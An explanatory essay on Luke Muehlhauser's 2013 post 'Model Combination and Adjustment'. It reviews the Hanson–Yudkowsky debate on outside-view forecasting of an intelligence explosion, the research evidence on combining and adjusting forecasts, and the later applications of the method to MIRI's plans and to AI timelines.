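# Luke Muehlhauser's "Model Combination and Adjustment": forecasting with several outside views

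## What dispute was the post answering, and what does it propose?

*Model Combination and Adjustment* is a short essay on forecasting that Luke Muehlhauser published on 17 July 2013 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. At the time, he headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of machines more intelligent than people. The essay is about how to forecast something that is unlike anything before it and that nobody understands well enough to work out from its parts. Muehlhauser advises comparing it with several kinds of past case instead of one, weighting each comparison by its relevance, and then correcting the combined forecast with specific knowledge about the case.

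The post responds to a long-running disagreement between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI. They disagreed about the future of AI and about what sort of reasoning could help predict it.

### Inside and outside views

A forecaster who takes an *inside view* predicts from a detailed picture of how the particular case works. For example, they might break a project into steps, estimate each one and get a total of six weeks. A forecaster who takes an *outside view* ignores those details and predicts from how similar cases turned out. If other projects like this one took three months, this one probably will too. The past cases that the forecaster counts as similar are the *reference class*, and Muehlhauser also calls the outside view "reference class forecasting".

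The terms come from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used them in a 1993 paper, and the outside view gained its good reputation from experiments on how people plan. One of these was about Christmas shopping, a subject on which the Canadian researchers Roger Buehler and Dale Griffin published a study in 2003, according to CBS News. Yudkowsky gives the numbers in a 2010 essay, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One group had to describe exactly where, when and how they would shop, and on average they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group was asked only when they expected to finish, and their average answer was four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in detail had made the forecasts worse.

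Strictly speaking, that experiment compares more detail with less, since neither group had to consult its own record. A study of Japanese students comes closer to a test of the outside view. The students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked when they had completed similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline, so they already had the information to forecast correctly but did not use it.

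### The quarrel over an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this idea at length in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. MIRI collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it far surpasses the rest of the world.

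Hanson wanted an outside view. As early as October 2005 Hanson, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, had asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the process behind an innovation instead of checking how long similar innovations took. For machine intelligence he chose as his reference class the few occasions on which growth itself sped up. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had modelled world output since two million B.C. as a combination of three growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. In June 2008 he presented the pattern to general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with roughly these figures:

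| Economy | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |
| Next (Hanson's forecast) | a week to a month | 60- to 250-fold |

The last row assumes that the next jump will be about as large as the previous two. (Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 about three months, so the printed range is somewhat shorter than these rounded figures.) Hanson used the same record to roughly date the next transition. The hunting economy doubled nine times before farming replaced it, and the farming economy doubled seven times. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times, which would make a new transition overdue. A comparison with the much older growth of animal brains gave a date of around 2075 instead. Hanson acknowledged that this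 evidence was thin. He thought it foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the patterns.

The forecast rested on a rule about which concepts to trust. In December 2008, Hanson argued that new theories and categories are easy to invent and can only be tested on familiar matters, where mistakes show. For remote and unfamiliar matters, he therefore favored concepts already proven on familiar ones. He wrote that "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Economic growth was a field with such proven concepts. According to a comment under the 2008 post *Whence Your Abstractions?*, thousands of researchers had spent decades vetting them.

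Yudkowsky thought that this took a good method far outside its range. He had made the case in June 2008 in *The Outside View's Domain*, a mock-Platonic dialogue. In it Plato argues that because waking comes from sleep, life must come from death, and he dismisses every objection as an inside view. His opponent asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns down and does not light again. Plato finds his own comparison self-evident, but his opponent disagrees, and they cannot use the outside view to settle which comparison is right. The opponent says that when it is unclear what resembles what, this is a sign that the method has stopped working. Yudkowsky gives the last word to Plato, who fairly points out that two people who argue about causes may find it easier to settle their dispute and still agree on something foolish.

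Yudkowsky's alternative was a "weak inside view", in which the forecaster thinks through the causes at work but draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when the evidence strongly favors one side. For instance, Moore's Law, the steady doubling in the power of computer chips, depends on engineers who think at human speed. If those engineers were software running a million times faster, Yudkowsky would expect chips to improve faster, but he would not try to say by how much.

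The 2010 essay examines what the planning experiments justify. In the students' case, Yudkowsky wrote, a forecaster has a long list of earlier predictions and outcomes, all about as similar to one another as they are to the new case, like balls drawn from one barrel. The forecaster also has separate evidence that thinking harder about the details makes the predictions worse, and that evidence justifies looking up the past result and then refusing to hear further argument. Yudkowsky allowed that Hanson's growth figures are an interesting argument, but he found nothing in them to show that further argument about AI would do harm. The evidence for such harm comes from studies of homework. His point is sound, but it does not establish that anyone's inside view of AI is accurate.

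Yudkowsky also gave the name *reference class tennis* to what happens when people take outside views of something new. Each side insists on its own reference class, and neither can show that it is the right one. A LessWrong user called taw put the "Singularity" in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by taw's count had a success rate of 0%. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought Moore's Law was the natural comparison. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution, and conclude that anyone who expected business as usual would look absurdly cautious. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class. He and Hanson soon had a similar disagreement in the comments under the essay. Hanson thought the obvious outside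 view of a meeting with aliens was the history of earlier contacts. Yudkowsky asked why it was not the trend within that history, towards more peaceful contact as technology advanced.

Hanson objected in the comments to the charge that he was trying to end the conversation. He replied that he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had, and had offered much more than one projection. He held that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded the concepts are. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually shut down debate, but maintained that the 2008 post on the singularity had done so by warning in advance that people would make excuses for treating this case as an exception.

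By 2013 the positions had shifted a little. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) repeated the complaint that everyone who uses the outside view "seems to come up with a different reference class and a different answer". People then go home with their reference class, he wrote, like children with a ball. He also found the answers too specific, and said nobody should be able to tell him that the next growth mode will have a doubling time of "between a month and a year". He took that range from his reading of Hanson's 1998 work. It differs from the 2008 range of a week to a month, and in 2010 he had reported the forecast as one to two weeks. The differences between these versions give his complaint some support. He conceded, though, that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspect form of argument.

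Hanson denied in *Foom Debate, Again* that he believed in one true analogy. He saw the transitions to humans, farming and industry as only a "useful if weak" starting point. To him, they suggested that such events are very rare, that the gains have spread more evenly each time, and that better ways of sharing innovations were the main cause. But he held that most of the concepts for thinking about a sudden AI takeoff should come from the study of economic growth.

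### What Muehlhauser proposed

Muehlhauser first argues that an outside view works best when the reference class has a causal structure similar to that of the thing being forecast. An inside view works best when the forecaster understands the causal structure well and knows of very few other things that share it. Someone planning an ordinary textbook should look at how long other textbooks took, while someone choosing a spaceship for the first Moon landing needs detailed physics and engineering. His other example is the speed at which a single processor runs steps one after another. The outside view, based on decades of increase, suggested that speeds would keep rising, but the physics of energy use and heat pointed to trouble around 2005. The trend broke in 2004, though some readers doubted that anyone had forecast this beforehand.

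The hard cases are those in which the thing being forecast seems to differ in structure from everything else and its own structure is obscure. Muehlhauser says the right procedure for these "remains a matter of debate", and he quotes Yudkowsky, who favors the weak inside view, and Hanson, who favors tested concepts. His own contribution is the view that Yudkowsky's later complaint about excessive precision and Hanson's later denial that there is one true analogy both point to the danger of relying on any single reference class. This is a generous reading of Hanson, who was asking people to prefer the categories of one well-tested field, not to spread their trust widely.

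Muehlhauser proposes using many outside views at once and weighting each by how relevant it seems. He presents this as an existing method, which statisticians call model combination and machine-learning researchers call ensemble learning. He also cites Nate Silver's election forecasts, venture capitalists' assessments of startups, and the "foxes", the forecasters who did best in Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political judgement.

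Muehlhauser's worked example is choosing a restaurant on a first visit to San Francisco. Yelp reviews provide one outside view, a friend's opinion provides another, and the fact that the visitor usually enjoys Asian food more than other cuisines provides a third. The visitor weights each view by how reliably it tends to predict enjoyment, combines them, and chooses a restaurant called Osha Thai.

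Muehlhauser gives no formula, and he allows the combined judgement to be qualitative. The simplest numerical version is a weighted sum. If model *i* gives the estimate *xᵢ* and has the weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to one, the combined estimate from *n* models is *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*. He says in a note that he chose "combination" over "averaging" because the standard Bayesian form of model averaging assumes that exactly one model is true.

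To apply such a weighted sum to the dispute about AI, suppose, with invented numbers, that the history of economic transitions gives a 90% chance of a new growth mode this century, and that the history of failed prophecies gives 0%. A forecaster who weights them at 0.6 and 0.4 arrives at 54%. Another who weights them at 0.2 and 0.8 arrives at 18%. If each had used only one class, and they had chosen different ones, their forecasts would have been 90% and 0%. Combining the classes narrows the gap from 90 points to 36 and lets the forecasters trace it to their weights, but it does not show whose weights are right.

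This problem is easy to miss in the restaurant example, because a person who has eaten hundreds of meals knows roughly how much weight to give Yelp or Jade. Muehlhauser's general description of the method makes a weaker claim, that people should weight each reference class by how relevant they *think* it is. For a restaurant, relevance and track record are much the same, but an unprecedented event has no such track record, so forecasters have only their own sense of relevance to go on.

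The second step is adjustment. A forecaster who knows something about the particular case, and is "very careful", can probably improve on the combined judgement with an inside view. In Muehlhauser's restaurant example, somebody gives him miracle fruit for the first time before dinner. He knows that it contains miraculin, a molecule that binds to the taste buds and makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. His earlier evidence about Osha Thai didn't cover this effect, so he now predicts that he would not particularly enjoy the meal. A forecaster can also use adjustment to add a general expectation about restaurant food, if the original combination left it out.

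Muehlhauser departs furthest here from Hanson's 2008 advice, which was to expect excuses for why the present case is special and to distrust them. He doesn't fully adopt Yudkowsky's position either, because he uses the inside view only after the outside views, and only "in some cases". The miracle fruit is an easy case because the mechanism is known and the effect has a clear direction and lasts an hour. Yudkowsky's argument about faster engineers also implies a direction, but he declined to estimate the size of the effect.

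Muehlhauser closes the essay by suggesting that people stop saying "the outside view" and instead say "an outside view" or "some outside views". He argues that "the" privileges one reference class, which can make people overconfident in its prediction and leave out their uncertainty about whether it is the right model. The phrase can also stop a conversation, whereas talking about several outside views invites people to discuss what each implies and how much weight it deserves. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2010, but Muehlhauser's remedy is much milder. To show that small changes of wording can affect thought, Muehlhauser cites a study of gender-neutral language, which a later commenter expected not to hold up. Another reader offered a better parallel from mathematics, where people say "an algebraic closure", never "the", which reminds them that somebody had to choose one.

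Muehlhauser says there is "a lot more to say" about combination and adjustment, and the post leaves large gaps for anyone who wants to follow its advice. He gives no rule for deciding which reference classes to admit, or for telling when two of them are the same class under different names. He does not explain how to set the weights where no track record exists, or how far an adjustment may move the result. He never applies the method to the intelligence explosion, which Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about. He also reports no test of the whole procedure. Silver's forecasts and Tetlock's foxes appear in the essay as examples of combining several views, before it introduces adjustment.

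## What evidence supports combining forecasts and then adjusting them?

The evidence for Muehlhauser's method is much stronger for combining forecasts than for adjusting them. Researchers have tested combination for more than fifty years, and a combined forecast is nearly always more accurate than a typical single one. Adjustment has improved forecasts in some settings but made them much worse in others.

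### Why combining reduces error

If several estimates of the same quantity are each right on average and their random errors are independent, the errors partly cancel when a forecaster combines the estimates. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's course notes, *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, derive the best weights for this case. If estimate *i* has weight *wᵢ* and standard error *σᵢ* (the typical size of its error), the weighted sum has a variance of *w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ²*. With weights that add up to one, this variance is smallest when *wᵢσᵢ²* is the same for every estimate, so each weight must be proportional to 1/*σᵢ²*. An estimate with twice the standard error of another therefore gets a quarter of its weight.

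For example, suppose three reference classes suggest that a project will take 12, 18 and 24 months, with standard errors of 2, 4 and 4 months. The values of 1/*σ²* are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16, so the weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The combined estimate is 8 + 3 + 4 = 15 months, with a standard error of about 1.6 months, compared with 2 months for the best single estimate. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan find this rule a bit too aggressive in practice because errors are rarely independent, and they lean towards weights proportional to 1/*σ*. In this example, those weights give an estimate of 16.5 months with a standard error of about 1.7 months, only slightly larger than under the first rule.

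If the standard errors in this invented example were accurate, three estimates would lie this far apart only about 2% of the time. Probably one of the classes is less reliable than it looks, or concerns a different sort of project. Muehlhauser objected to relying on one reference class because it hides uncertainty about the model, and reporting "15 months, give or take 1.6" after combining several classes hides it too. Another formula in the course notes includes this uncertainty by treating each estimate as a probability distribution and averaging the distributions. The variance of the result is the average of the separate variances plus the variance among the estimates. Here that is 12 + 24 = 36, which gives a forecast of 18 months, give or take 6.

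Correlation between the estimates' errors matters even more. If two estimates have the same typical error *σ*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average has a typical error of *σ*√((1 + *ρ*)/2). Averaging two independent estimates therefore cuts the error by 29%, but at a correlation of 0.8 the cut is only 5%. At that correlation, averaging more estimates of the same kind can never cut the error by more than 11%. Five reference classes that all rest on the same economic history may therefore be barely more accurate together than one alone.

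In principle, a forecaster can adjust the weights for correlation between the errors. van Dijk and Franses (2019), in *Combining expert-adjusted forecasts*, give the best weight for the first of two estimates as (*σ₂²* − *σ₁₂*)/(*σ₁²* + *σ₂²* − 2*σ₁₂*), where *σ₁₂* is the covariance of the errors. For the 12-month and 18-month estimates above, a correlation of 0.8 makes the weights 4/3 and −1/3, and the combined estimate is 10 months. This is lower than either estimate because the two tend to err in the same direction, the noisier one by more, so when the noisier one is higher, both are probably too high. But the result depends heavily on the correlation, which the forecaster has to estimate. Clemen (1989), in the review *Combining forecasts*, concluded from large comparisons that it is usually better to ignore correlations when setting the weights.

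### Why "combination" and not "averaging"

In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight is the probability that it alone produced the data. In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, Minka (2002) calls this "soft model selection", because the weights reflect only temporary uncertainty about which model is true. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to a single model.

In Minka's example, three circles overlap, and a point belongs to a category if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is a model that predicts that the points inside it belong. An equal vote among the three models is always right. Bayesian averaging instead shifts its weight to whichever model fits slightly better, so it becomes less accurate as more data come in. This shift would eventually happen even if the models' error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

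Muehlhauser's technical note on the word "combination" is based on a 2011 paper by Monteith, Carroll and colleagues that tested this idea. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* first shows that averaging can give very different weights to models of similar accuracy. On 100 examples, a model with 95% accuracy gets 17 times the weight of a model with 94% accuracy, although the two differ by one correct answer. The researchers instead applied the same Bayesian rule to whole combinations of models. They trained ten decision trees and gave each a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, which produced 59,049 possible weighted votes. Then they weighted each of those votes by how well it explained the training data.

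The comparison covered 50 standard classification datasets. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives every tree one vote. Boosting trains later trees with more weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 82.37% |
| Bagging | 82.79% |
| Boosting | 83.62% |
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.64% |
| Bayesian model combination | 83.93% |

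Averaging did worse than a single tree. Combination's lead over averaging was statistically significant, but its lead over bagging and boosting was not. A second version, with a cleverer search of the possible weights, reached 84.02% and significantly beat bagging as well, but not boosting. The abstract's claim that even the simplest version "outperforms" bagging and boosting is therefore too strong. Two of the 50 datasets also account for about 70% of the average gap between bagging and Bayesian averaging.

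Monteith and colleagues also built a task in which one component was exactly right and the others were not. Bayesian averaging had an error rate of 0.006 on that task, against 0.071 for bagging. So the difference between averaging and combining matters in practice. Someone is averaging if they think that either the history of economic growth or the history of failed prophecies is the correct guide to AI but don't know which, and combining if they think each captures part of the truth.

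The experiments are less useful for choosing the weights in a one-off forecast, because the method learned its weights from examples with known answers, which a one-off forecast lacks.

### How combined forecasts have performed

Clemen described the results of research up to 1989 as "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts improved accuracy, whether the forecasts came from people, economic models or extrapolated trends. Simple averages often did as well as more elaborate ways of combining forecasts. In a forecasting competition with 1,001 economic time series, a simple average of several methods did better than a more sophisticated combination of them.

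Armstrong (2001) found in *Combining Forecasts* that, across 30 comparisons, equally weighted combinations had errors 12.5% smaller on average than those of their components, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%. The size of the reductions is more informative than the fact that all 30 comparisons showed one, because by the usual measures of error, an equal average can never have a larger error than its components have on average. For example, if two forecasts are 40 and 60 and the truth is 50, each is off by 10 and their average is exactly right. If the truth is 70, the forecasts are off by 30 and 10, and their average is off by 20, which is also the average of the two errors, so combining them gains nothing.

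A combined forecast would have more trouble beating the single best method, but forecasters seldom know in advance which method that is. Armstrong cites a 1998 study by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam that compared seven technology-forecasting models on 47 datasets. The combined forecast beat the model that best fit the past data in 77% of cases.

The benefit of combining forecasts depended heavily on how varied their methods or theories were. In a study of company earnings, combining two sets of human forecasts cut the error by 0.6% and combining two extrapolations cut it by 2.1%, but combining a human forecast with an extrapolation cut it by 5.2%. Among 22 economists, averaging the forecasts of people who held different economic theories helped more than averaging those of people who shared one. Most of the benefit usually came from the first five or so forecasts. Several studies also found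 larger gains at longer horizons, where uncertainty is greater, although "longer" in this literature means eighteen months or five years. For someone choosing reference classes, these results suggest using a few that rest on different evidence rather than many similar ones.

The evidence on weights gives less support to Muehlhauser's advice to weight each class by how relevant it seems. In a laboratory study by Ilan Fischer and Nigel Harvey, people combined the forecasts of four forecasters. Their chosen weights beat equal weights when they received good feedback about each forecaster's accuracy, but did worse when the feedback was poor. Where a long record existed, as with rainfall and river flow, weights based on past accuracy cut the error by 14.6%, compared with 9.4% for equal weights. In economics, the records were often too unstable to use. For example, the ranking of 12 American forecasting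 services in 1971 was negatively related to their ranking in 1972.

Armstrong therefore recommends equal weights unless there is strong evidence for different weights. When only knowledge of the subject can guide the choice, he suggests asking about five experts to set weights independently, and returning to equal weights if they disagree much. He calls this advice speculative. When emotions are involved, he says people should set the weights before they see the forecasts, since otherwise they tend to favor the forecast they already believe.

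Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, reached much the same conclusion two decades later. Simple averages often beat weights that should in theory be better, which forecasters call the "forecast combination puzzle". Part of the explanation is that the ideal weights depend on error variances and covariances, and mistakes in estimating these can reduce accuracy more than the better weights improve it. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, against far more complicated entries. Wang and colleagues also warn that combining forecasts is unlikely to help much when they all draw on the same information.

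One study supports weighting by similarity. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) first tested predictions about private-equity investments, and found that a whole reference class of comparable deals gave better predictions than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. They then forecast film revenues using ratings of how similar each new film was to earlier ones, and these forecasts beat regression models. Dan Lovallo explains in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that people could judge similarity from just a poster and a line or two of description, and that the reference class contained 40 other films. People's sense of relevance can therefore be informative. But all 40 comparisons were films with known revenues, and the researchers could check whether similar films earned similar amounts, so this was a different kind of judgement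 from deciding how far the arrival of farming resembles the arrival of AI.

The "foxes" Muehlhauser cites took part in a forecasting tournament for political experts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003. Tetlock divided the experts by their answers to a questionnaire about how they thought. "Hedgehogs" explained events with one big idea, while the more accurate foxes drew on many sources and doubted grand schemes. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a blog post on what AI forecasters can learn from Tetlock's work, reports that all the experts, including the foxes, did worse than simple algorithms. Some of these algorithms just extended the trend in each case, which amounts to using a single outside view. The foxes' success fits Muehlhauser's advice, but it is a correlation between a style of thinking and accuracy, and Tetlock was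 not testing a weighted set of reference classes.

Tetlock's later work offers stronger evidence. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project, which he ran with Barbara Mellers, competed in a forecasting tournament organized by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions about world events. The project combined their probabilities and then "extremized" the result, pushing it closer to 0 or 100%. These combined forecasts did at least as well as the best individual volunteers. The project also gave some volunteers, chosen at random, about an hour of training, and the trained group was more accurate in all four years. The training covered comparison classes, averaging, probability and common biases, so the experiment cannot show which part worked. When forecasters labelled the principles they had used, comparison classes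 were the only one with a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Most questions had answers within a year, and the blog post acknowledges that the results are not direct evidence about forecasts of advanced AI.

### When adjustment helps and when it hurts

The idea of correcting a forecast in two stages is much older than Muehlhauser's post. In *Intuitive Prediction: Biases and Corrective Procedures* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky advised forecasters to choose a reference class, find its average and spread, and make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. Forecasters should then move the estimate towards the class average, and move it further the less accurately such estimates predict outcomes. If *r* is the correlation between intuitive estimates and outcomes, the corrected forecast is the class average plus *r* times the difference between the estimate and that average.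 Suppose similar projects took 24 months on average and a planner expects 12. With a correlation of 0.5, the forecast should be 18 months. With a correlation of zero, it should be 24 months, even if the plan looks convincing.

Some facts justify a much larger correction. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that reliably predicts whether a certain man will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule the formula, even without statistics on filmgoers with broken legs. Muehlhauser's miracle fruit is a similar case. But people think they have found such exceptions far too often. Clemen describes research, inspired by Meehl's 1954 book, in which psychologists fitted a simple statistical model to an expert's past judgements. The model "virtually always" predicted new cases better than the expert did. On balance, the expert's departures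 from their usual rule had made their predictions less accurate.

Companies that forecast their sales provide the largest body of evidence. Software produces a first forecast for each product, and staff change it when they expect something unusual, such as a promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of them. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

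*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper, reports detailed results for four such companies. Three were manufacturers that forecast monthly, and one was a retailer that forecast weekly. The table gives the error as a percentage of actual sales, before and after adjustment.

| Adjustment | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
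|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the median error and increased the mean error, which suggests that most did little harm but some overshot badly. The retailer's staff moved the forecast in the wrong direction in 51% of their upward adjustments, about as often as if they had chosen the direction at random. Some of the apparent successes also partly reflect a poor initial forecast. When the retailer's staff adjusted downward, the mean error fell to 28.5%, but repeating the previous week's sales would have given 24.5%.

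Fildes and colleagues attribute much of the damage from adjustments to optimism. They also cite experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without any special information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In one, people kept adjusting even while a display showed that it was costing them money. But adjustments based on reliable information about a specific event usually improved forecasts.

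*Formalizing judgemental adjustment of model-based forecasts* (Franses, 2006) seems to contradict these findings. Franses simulated an expert who adjusts forecasts of American inflation by fixed rules. Small adjustments did better than large ones, and adjusting every time gave very poor results. The findings probably differ because the sales staff made large changes when they thought they had strong information, so a large change was partly a sign of a good reason, while in the simulation the size was set by rule. Both results are compatible with adjusting rarely, for a strong reason, and by somewhat less than seems right. Franses also wants forecasters to log each adjustment and the reason for it, so they can later check whether their adjustments help.

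van Dijk and Franses state exactly when an adjustment pays. Let *σ* be the typical error of the original forecast, *v* the typical size of the adjustment, and *ρ* the correlation between the adjustment and the error it is meant to correct. If neither the forecasts nor the adjustments lean in one direction on average, adjusting reduces the squared error only when *ρ* is greater than *v*/2*σ*. Someone whose adjustments are as large as the typical error needs a correlation above 0.5. With a correlation of 0.3, adjustments of that size would raise the typical error by 18%. Adjustments three-tenths as large would lower it by 5%. Modest insight can therefore be useful, but only in small doses.

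Armstrong describes a study of 15 performing-arts events in which a statistical model forecast attendance with an average error of 31.2%. Managers saw the model's forecasts and adjusted them using their own judgement, which raised the average error to 34.8%. Averaging the model's forecasts with the managers' reduced the error to 28.9%. Averaging the two is the same as making half of each adjustment, so the managers knew something useful but adjusted too far.

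Having several people adjust separately may also help. Van Dijk and Franses show that two adjusted forecasts can each be worse than the original models and still produce a better average, provided that the adjustments tend to go in opposite directions. In one of their cases, two models have independent errors with a variance of 1, so averaging them reduces the variance to 0.5. Adjustment raises each model's variance to 1.1, but if the covariance between the two adjustments is −0.5, the average of the adjusted forecasts has a variance of 0.3.

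Their only real example is small and gives mixed results. They treated the US Federal Reserve's 2012 forecasts of economic growth in 2013 as the models, and a survey of private forecasters as the adjusted versions. The survey's average was closer to actual growth than the Fed's forecasts in the first two rounds and further from it in the last two.

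## How was the approach used in reasoning about AI at MIRI and Open Philanthropy?

Few people are on record as using Muehlhauser's procedure to think about AI. The list of links under *Model Combination and Adjustment* has 29 entries, including translations and duplicates, and most of them concern charity, ethics or forecasting in general. A critic of MIRI's plans made the fullest attempt to apply the procedure to AI, six weeks after the post was published. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, later gave weights to several models of when advanced AI would arrive, but the similarity doesn't prove that Muehlhauser influenced them. David Manheim, for instance, gave much the same advice in 2020 without knowing of Muehlhauser's post.

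### Wei Dai's question about MIRI's plan

In 2013 MIRI was considering a plan in which a small team would eventually build a "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligent machine that reliably acts in humanity's interests. The researcher Carl Shulman expected the team to adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Wei Dai (2013), in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, doubted that any team could meet those standards. A design would rest on many philosophical assumptions, which might then govern the world permanently, and philosophers have solved almost no significant problem to general agreement.

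Dai, who had independently developed some of the same ideas in decision theory as Yudkowsky, had until then paid little attention to the argument about inside and outside views. He thought it obvious that no outside view could rule out an intelligence explosion, and that even a small chance of one justified far more preparation. But he thought the outside view was relevant to MIRI's plan. Yudkowsky had written that the outside view beats the inside view when problems have similar causes, people are too optimistic and unforeseen troubles are common, and Dai asked whether anyone would deny that this description fitted philosophy. He then quoted both of Muehlhauser's steps and asked readers which reference classes to use besides past attempts to solve philosophical problems, and what inside-view adjustment could justify a team in believing that it had correct solutions to a whole range of such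 problems.

One reader replied that the reference class was biased because people usually reclassify philosophical problems as science once they are solved, leaving the unsolved ones in philosophy. An earlier suggestion by the philosopher David Chalmers for avoiding this bias came up in the discussion. He proposed taking the questions that philosophers considered important in, say, 1711, and seeing how far later experts came to agree on them. Chalmers predicted less agreement than in other fields, but he had no surveys to check this against.

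Dai's own answer was to narrow the reference class. He said the problems that left philosophy were generally ones where people could check a proposed solution by proof or experiment, which did not seem true of the problems in designing a Friendly AI. The reply was that nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy. Dai's distinction is plausible, but it relies on a theory of why some problems get solved, so he needed inside-view reasoning to decide what belonged in his outside view.

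Yudkowsky offered something like the adjustment Dai had asked for. He expected the true answers to hard philosophical problems to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusion. Dai pointed out that the answer to P versus NP, a problem in computer science, fits in a single bit, and the problem is still hard. In philosophy there isn't even an agreed way to prove an answer. People can only become more confident slowly, by looking for faults in an answer and not finding any.

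Yudkowsky also denied that past philosophers belonged in his reference class. Those who cannot agree about free will seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures", who thought, talked and approached problems in ways he never would. He named only Gary Drescher as comparable, an AI researcher who, he said, had solved free will the same way he had. Yudkowsky would have been nervous if Drescher had then spent decades applying Yudkowsky's methods to another of the problems without success, even though that would be only a single case.

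Dai answered that he was worried about Yudkowsky reaching wrong answers and believing them to be right, not about him failing. He also suggested a closer comparison, with the people who first came up with utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction (a mathematical theory of ideal prediction), all of whom, he said, had missed problems that others found later. This comparison is harder to dismiss than one with philosophers in general, because Yudkowsky's own work builds on some of these ideas. Dai added that even Drescher had doubts about a theory of decisions that Dai thought was needed to answer the question of free will.

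Paul Christiano, a researcher then affiliated with MIRI, questioned whether anyone had to solve these problems to get a good outcome. He argued that there are usually many ways to do something, and that they are unlikely to all require the same impossible step. He supported this with a very broad outside view: "A lot of things have turned out to be possible." Another reader suggested looking at earlier species and societies that had been highly successful.

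Dai got several new reference classes, but nobody in the discussion gave any of them a weight, though Yudkowsky in effect gave the philosophers a weight of zero, which Muehlhauser's procedure allows. The exchange did not settle how confident MIRI should be. As Muehlhauser had hoped, however, talking about several outside views kept the conversation going and made it more specific, because the two sides ended up discussing which earlier thinkers Yudkowsky resembled and why.

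### Attempts to apply it to AI forecasts

A commenter on the original post came closer to a numerical forecast. The commenter knew of only two outside views that give a date for advanced AI, Kurzweil's trend in computing and Hanson's economic transitions. The commenter preferred Hanson's because machines that outdo people at everything seemed to be a change on the scale of those transitions, and because rapid growth in computing had begun only around 1940 and might stop. The commenter wanted to give Hanson's reasoning three quarters of the weight and current trends, in more than just hardware, one quarter, but did not know how to do this.

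The combination would be a simple weighted sum, but someone would first have to build models that turn current trends into a probability for each year, which is harder. A hardware trend shows when a computer of a given power will become affordable, but not how much power advanced AI needs.

Muehlhauser himself returned to AI in March 2014, in *Is my view contrarian?* (Muehlhauser 2014). He believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would most likely have extremely bad long-term effects. A survey of the 100 most cited authors in AI suggested that they were less pessimistic. But he thought that most AI researchers had spent little time on long-term effects, and that those who had spent more, including himself, had no special record of accurate forecasts. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to make a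 career of studying it.

Expert opinion can vary a lot between polls, too. At a 2011 conference on quantum physics, 42% of those polled expected a useful quantum computer in 10 to 25 years, compared with 22% at another conference two years later. When no group of experts was clearly trustworthy, Muehlhauser went straight to asking whether he had good reason to think himself right. He named the method in connection with AI, calling his approach to that question "a kind of model combination and adjustment", but he left the explanation for a future post and didn't show how he weighted anything.

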